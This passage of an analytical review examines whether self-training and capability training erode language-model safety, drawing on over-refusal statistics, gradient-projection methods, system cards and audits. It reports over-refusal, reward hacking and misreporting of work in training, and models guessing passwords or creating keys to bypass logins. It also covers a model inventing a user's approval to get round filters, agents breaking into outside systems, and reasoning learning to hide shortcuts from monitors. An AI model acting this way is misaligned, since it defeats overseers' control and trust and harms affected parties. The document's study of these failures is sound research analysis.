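| 500 | 73.8% | 0.8% | 60.4% |

The middle two columns trade off sharply, while the last hardly changes. Maths accuracy is therefore almost useless for telling whether a model has become too cautious. The jump in the bottom row is odd, because the model was still trained on hundreds of refusals. Perhaps the harmless examples, which were much longer and contained DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, outweighed the refusals.

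More data reduced the trade-off, though. With 3,000 examples instead of 1,000, the same model refused only 2.4% of harmless prompts and gave harmful replies 4.7% of the time. More varied examples seem to have taught it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas changing the mixture had only made it more or less cautious overall.

THINKSAFE, which trains a model on its own filtered refusals, kept over-refusal low with no such tuning. Lee and colleagues found that it rose only from 1.2% to 2.0% in Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 61.6% after DirectRefusal. Their explanation is that the model also trains on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts, so it has little to unlearn. Suppose a guard model accepts a share α of those answers, and the model trains on the accepted ones. If s is any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct, then

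$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[s]\,\big| \leq 1 - \alpha$$

If the guard accepts 98% of the answers, the average accuracy of the training examples can differ from the model's usual accuracy by at most two points. The trained model's accuracy could change by more, because it may learn the examples imperfectly. The limit also doesn't apply to answers from a stronger model.

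Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tackle the conflict inside each update. They compute one direction of change that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two point partly against each other, they remove the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

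The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the directions conflict. For example, in a model with two weights, g_r might be (1, 0) and g_s might be (−1, 2). Without correction, the safety update would undo progress on the first weight. The inner product is −1, so the corrected update is (0, 2), which keeps the change to the second weight and drops the change to the first.

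With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general average fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A 14-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3, and its general average rose by half a point. The correction itself may explain only part of these results, because without it the smaller model was still very safe and scored 90.6% on MATH-500 instead of 93.1%. The researchers also mixed maths and coding problems into the training. GPT-4o graded the safety of the answers.

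Sun and colleagues say they have effectively eliminated the safety tax. Their claim holds for reasoning but not for helpfulness as a whole. Their training raised average over-refusal on three tests from 4.7% to 22.3%, and to 47.7% when they left out harmless prompts. Three rival methods did worse, at 35% to 65%. The model trained with SafeChain over-refused only 2% of the time, but it also resisted far fewer harmful requests.

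### Which combinations occur

Training has produced nearly every combination of changes in models' ability and safety. All the changes below are relative to the model before that training.

| Ability | Safety | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Up | About the same | Majority voting on maths alone |
| Up | Up | Majority voting on maths and jailbreak prompts, in most of the Qwen runs |
| Up | Down | Imitating long reasoning, as s1.1 did; voting on maths and ordinary requests, in both Qwen models |
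| Down | Up | Training a reasoning model only on refusals; voting on maths and jailbreak prompts, in most of the Llama runs |
| Down | Down | Voting on maths and ordinary requests, in Llama 3.2 3B |

Whether helpfulness and harmlessness rise together depends on both the training and the model. Both rose when the training gave the model practice at solving problems and at refusing, and when the model stayed stable. One rose while the other fell mostly when training covered only one of them and changed the model a lot, either towards another model's reasoning or towards a stock refusal. The same training recipe also led to different outcomes in Qwen and Llama models, so a developer can't safely assume that one model's result will hold for another.

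Over-refusal needs to be measured separately. The model that In's team trained without harmless examples would look good in this table, because its reasoning was slightly better and it gave almost no harmful replies, but it refused 85% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

### Comparing models and training one

Some researchers look for a trade-off by comparing many finished models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no correlation between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones (−0.10, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). The average model refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. So the safer models didn't get their scores by refusing everything.

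Safety and over-refusal can be unrelated across models even if making any one model safer also makes it refuse more harmless instructions. Suppose one model carries out 60% of harmful instructions and another carries out 20%, and both refuse 10% of harmless ones. Extra safety training might take the first model from 60% to 40% and the second from 20% to 10%, while doubling over-refusal in both to 20%. Comparing the finished models can't show this tradeoff, because each is measured only after its developer stopped training it.

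Comparisons between models can also wrongly suggest that capability reduces safety. Among the three reasoning models in *Safety Tax*, the more accurate ones also gave more harmful answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that harm grows in proportion to ability. All three came from the same starting model, which makes this a better comparison than most. But each had learned from different reasoning examples, which could have raised both accuracy and harm without either causing the other. In the maths-only voting runs, accuracy rose by as much as 14 points within a single model, while the attack success rate did not change.

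## Whether results from small models hold for the strongest ones

Most direct experiments on self-training used open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the experiments counted refusals. The strongest models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are far more capable, and their developers train them differently.

We can't simply extend the trends from smaller models, because they go in opposite directions. Progressive misalignment grew with model size, whereas the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's 2022 experiments shrank. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in a model's tendencies with scale among the limits of its analysis.

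The difference in training probably matters more than the difference in size. Absolute Zero rewarded only code, while leading laboratories combine capability training with safety training and test the result before release. Suppose capability training raises compliance with harmful requests by 10 percentage points and safety training lowers it by 12. An experiment without safety training would show a 10-point rise, but the released model's compliance would be 2 points lower than its predecessor's. Both measurements would be correct, but we could infer almost nothing about the 10-point rise from the released model's result.

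### How often the strongest models refuse

Anthropic publishes a report, called a system card, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model under two names. Both have the same weights, but Fable has stricter filters outside the model for subjects such as biology and hacking.

One of its tests comes close to separating the two kinds of training. Anthropic asked models to plan and run online influence campaigns, testing both the finished versions and "helpful-only" versions, which have had less training in harmlessness. In a scenario about discouraging people from voting, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 24 out of 32 and the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5. The finished versions refused this task and another about stirring up political division. So the newer model was better at the harmful task, but safety training still stopped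 the finished version from helping.

On plain harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Adding safety instructions to its prompt improved its answers. The decline is small and far less severe than the collapse that Yong and Bach found in open reasoning models.

Scores for released products can be hard to interpret because they often measure more than one model. In one test of Fable 5.1, attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read. A filter diverted about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time, and every success was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack every time. Those may have been easier cases, since the filter hadn't flagged them, but the 57%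 doesn't measure how training changed Fable 5.1.

### Successive Claude models

Anthropic also runs an automated audit of each model. An investigator model tests it in about 4,100 sessions, including attempts at misuse and opportunities to misbehave unprompted, and another model scores the tested model's behavior.

Alignment has neither steadily improved nor steadily worsened across Anthropic's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but Anthropic found it less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

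More capable models were not consistently better or worse aligned in these results. Sonnet 5 was not better aligned than the most capable models, as it should have been if capability training always eroded alignment faster than safety training could restore it. Opus 5 was better aligned than Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, even though Opus 5 was no more capable overall.

There are also differences between kinds of behaviour that the overall score doesn't show. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe users who said they had permission for something harmful. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to report unfinished work as finished.

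Even a real improvement in alignment may not make a model less dangerous. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered this earlier model the best-aligned it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A model that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does five times as much damage each time would cause two and a half times as much harm overall.

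### What happened during training

The most useful figures in the card for Mythos 5.1 are the rates of cheating and lying in training episodes. Anthropic measured these with automated classifiers and compared them with the rates for earlier models.

| Behaviour during reinforcement learning | Earlier Claude models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward, in coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% | about 0.06% |
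| Clearly misreporting its own work, in shared tasks | 0.59% for the oldest, 0.16% to 0.30% for recent ones | 0.18% |
| Misusing or searching for credentials, in a fixed set of older tasks | below 0.01% | none found |

These numbers are encouraging, but models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer tasks, its rate of credential misuse was 0.43%. Opus 4.8 judged the cheating, and it may miss tricks that a stronger model can find.

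Anthropic found one serious problem by reading transcripts. Some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt didn't include a password. The model earned reward for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get round the login. When the researchers tested Mythos 5.1 in other computer environments without this flaw, it tried to guess the login details every time. In about 20% of cases it attempted something worse.

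Anthropic concludes that the habit generalised from the faulty tasks. That's plausible, but every other released Claude model in the comparison also tried to get credentials every time. Training a copy of Mythos 5.1 without the faulty tasks would have shown how much they contributed. Either way, a refusal benchmark would have missed the problem, because the user's request was harmless.

Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible, and removed them from future training runs. It had missed these flaws partly because it checked the environments with older, less capable models that couldn't find the hacks. A similar problem could arise when models write their own training tasks, if the checker is weaker than the model being trained.

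Anthropic also tracked *grader awareness*, or how often Mythos 5.1 wrote about being graded when the prompt hadn't mentioned a grader. It did so in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed fairly constant throughout training after adjusting for task type and length. In tasks related to alignment, the rate was around 5% by the end. This looks better than the growing tendency to side with the grader in successive versions of o3, but the two results aren't directly comparable because a model can mention the grader without trying to please it, and vice versa.

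### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's recent history shows that safety can get worse from one frontier model to the next, and that a developer can notice. In summer 2026, during testing, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new safety training techniques. GPT-6 Astra was also more likely to respect safety restrictions, though eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

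The opposite happened with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

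This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't guarantee alignment, even at a company that trains for both. It doesn't show that capability training caused the failure, which could equally have come from a flawed reward or a mistake in the safety training.

Comparisons between released models are biased because they leave out the models a company decided not to release. Suppose a company trains four models in a row, and they misbehave in 3%, 2%, 6% and 2% of tests. If it doesn't release the third, outsiders see 3%, 2% and 2%, and might conclude that training never makes its models less safe. The Claude models in Anthropic's comparisons had passed its checks before release, so those comparisons may give the same misleading impression.

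### Why a good score may not mean a safer model

Developers repeat safety training with every generation and can hold back a model that fails safety tests. The case for optimism is that a small drop in refusals in one round of self-improvement therefore needn't build up over ten, though these safeguards only work for failures that the tests detect.

Training can also hide failures from the tests. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 30% of its tasks, and its written reasoning mentions the shortcut in 20% and omits it in the other 10%. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the model may learn to omit them from its reasoning while still taking them. The mentioned shortcuts might fall to 5% of tasks while the unmentioned ones rise to 25%. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would think the problem had shrunk by three quarters, although the model would still be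 taking shortcuts in 30% of its tasks.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures for four Claude models. Anthropic examined their internal activations for signs that the model regarded an audit as a test and that this influenced its behaviour. It found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

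cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour, or by how much. The size of the effect could be important. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 5% of the others. If it recognises 32% of tests, its measured rate is 3.7%. If its successor recognises 43%, the rate falls to 3.3%, although both models misbehave 5% of the time in real use. Of course, a model might also misbehave more when it thinks nothing is at stake, and then the tests would make it look worse than it is.

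Developers' own tests have already missed some failures. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner found Fable 5.1 using a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5, which was already on the market, had done the same thing. Anthropic reasonably rates the incident as minor, since neither model hid its actions or altered anything.

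Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5, which Anthropic's audit had found to be about as well aligned as Opus 4.8. After incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

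Anthropic acknowledges that the most worrying behaviour is hard to find before release, and says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. The kind of safety training also matters, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling a test improved behaviour outside that test less than training on ethical advice did. If developers relied on scenarios resembling their tests to train each generation, they could keep fixing the behaviour they test without improving the rest.

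### When models help build their successors

None of this shows how self-generated training signals affect a frontier model, because developers don't disclose how much of the signal comes from the model itself. Anthropic lists the sources of training data for Mythos 5.1 as internet text, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". It doesn't give proportions or identify the other models, and data from an older Claude model would raise different concerns from data from an unrelated one. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training data section for Mythos 5.2.

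The share may well grow. In its June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic raised the possibility that each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Scientific American reported that the company argued the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up.

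Such a loop would differ from the ones in the small-model experiments because a successor might learn from tasks, rewards and safety tests that its predecessor had designed. An error could then pass from one generation to the next even if each model started with fresh weights. People would have to check the predecessor's work, or have another model do it.

Claude models already do much of the checking. Mythos 5 was both investigator and judge in the audit of Mythos 5.1, and it reviewed a draft of Anthropic's findings. It called the draft accurate but pointed out some omissions, including gaps in the audit's coverage, so a model from the same family can be a useful critic. However, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which no Claude model had done since Opus 4.7. Even a slight bias would matter if Mythos 5.1 chose training examples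 for its successor, because small preferences could build up over many rounds, as Pope worries.

People still contribute a lot. Anthropic pays crowdworkers to compare answers and look for failures, and its staff wrote most of the audit's scenarios by hand. Wang and colleagues' argument about isolated systems therefore doesn't apply to current Claude models.

### What developers would need to measure

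The missing evidence is a series of safety scores from a single training run. Anthropic already saves copies of its models during training and tests some of them, so it could probably produce much of this evidence without a new research programme.

A developer would start with a model that has already had safety training and make three copies. The first would train only on supplied maths, coding and agent tasks. The second would train on the same tasks plus a fixed set of safety examples, in the same proportion throughout. The third would also get those safety examples, but would write and grade its own capability tasks. Comparing the first two copies would show how much the safety examples offset any loss of safety from capability training. Comparing the last two would show whether having the model write and grade its own tasks adds any risk.

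The developer should test every saved copy of the model without outside filters or replacement models. The tests would cover refusals, harmless requests, and long agent tasks in which the model could cheat, exceed its permissions or misreport its work. To check for evaluation awareness, researchers could suppress the internal signs that the model recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

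Frontier models also need much larger tests than small ones, because their failures are rarer. If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1 working around safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of completions, in one case by inventing a quotation from a user approving a deletion. A benchmark the size of HarmBench would almost certainly miss behaviour that rare.

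Running the same three copies at 8 billion parameters, at 70 billion and at the frontier would test whether results from small models hold for the strongest ones. If safety declined at a similar rate at all three sizes without safety training, the open-model studies would be a reasonable guide to what developers have to counteract. If the decline grew with size, as progressive misalignment did, those studies would understate the problem. Developers would also have to publish results for the models they shelve, since a run like GPT-6.1 Astra's probably shows more about how safety fails than several successful runs.
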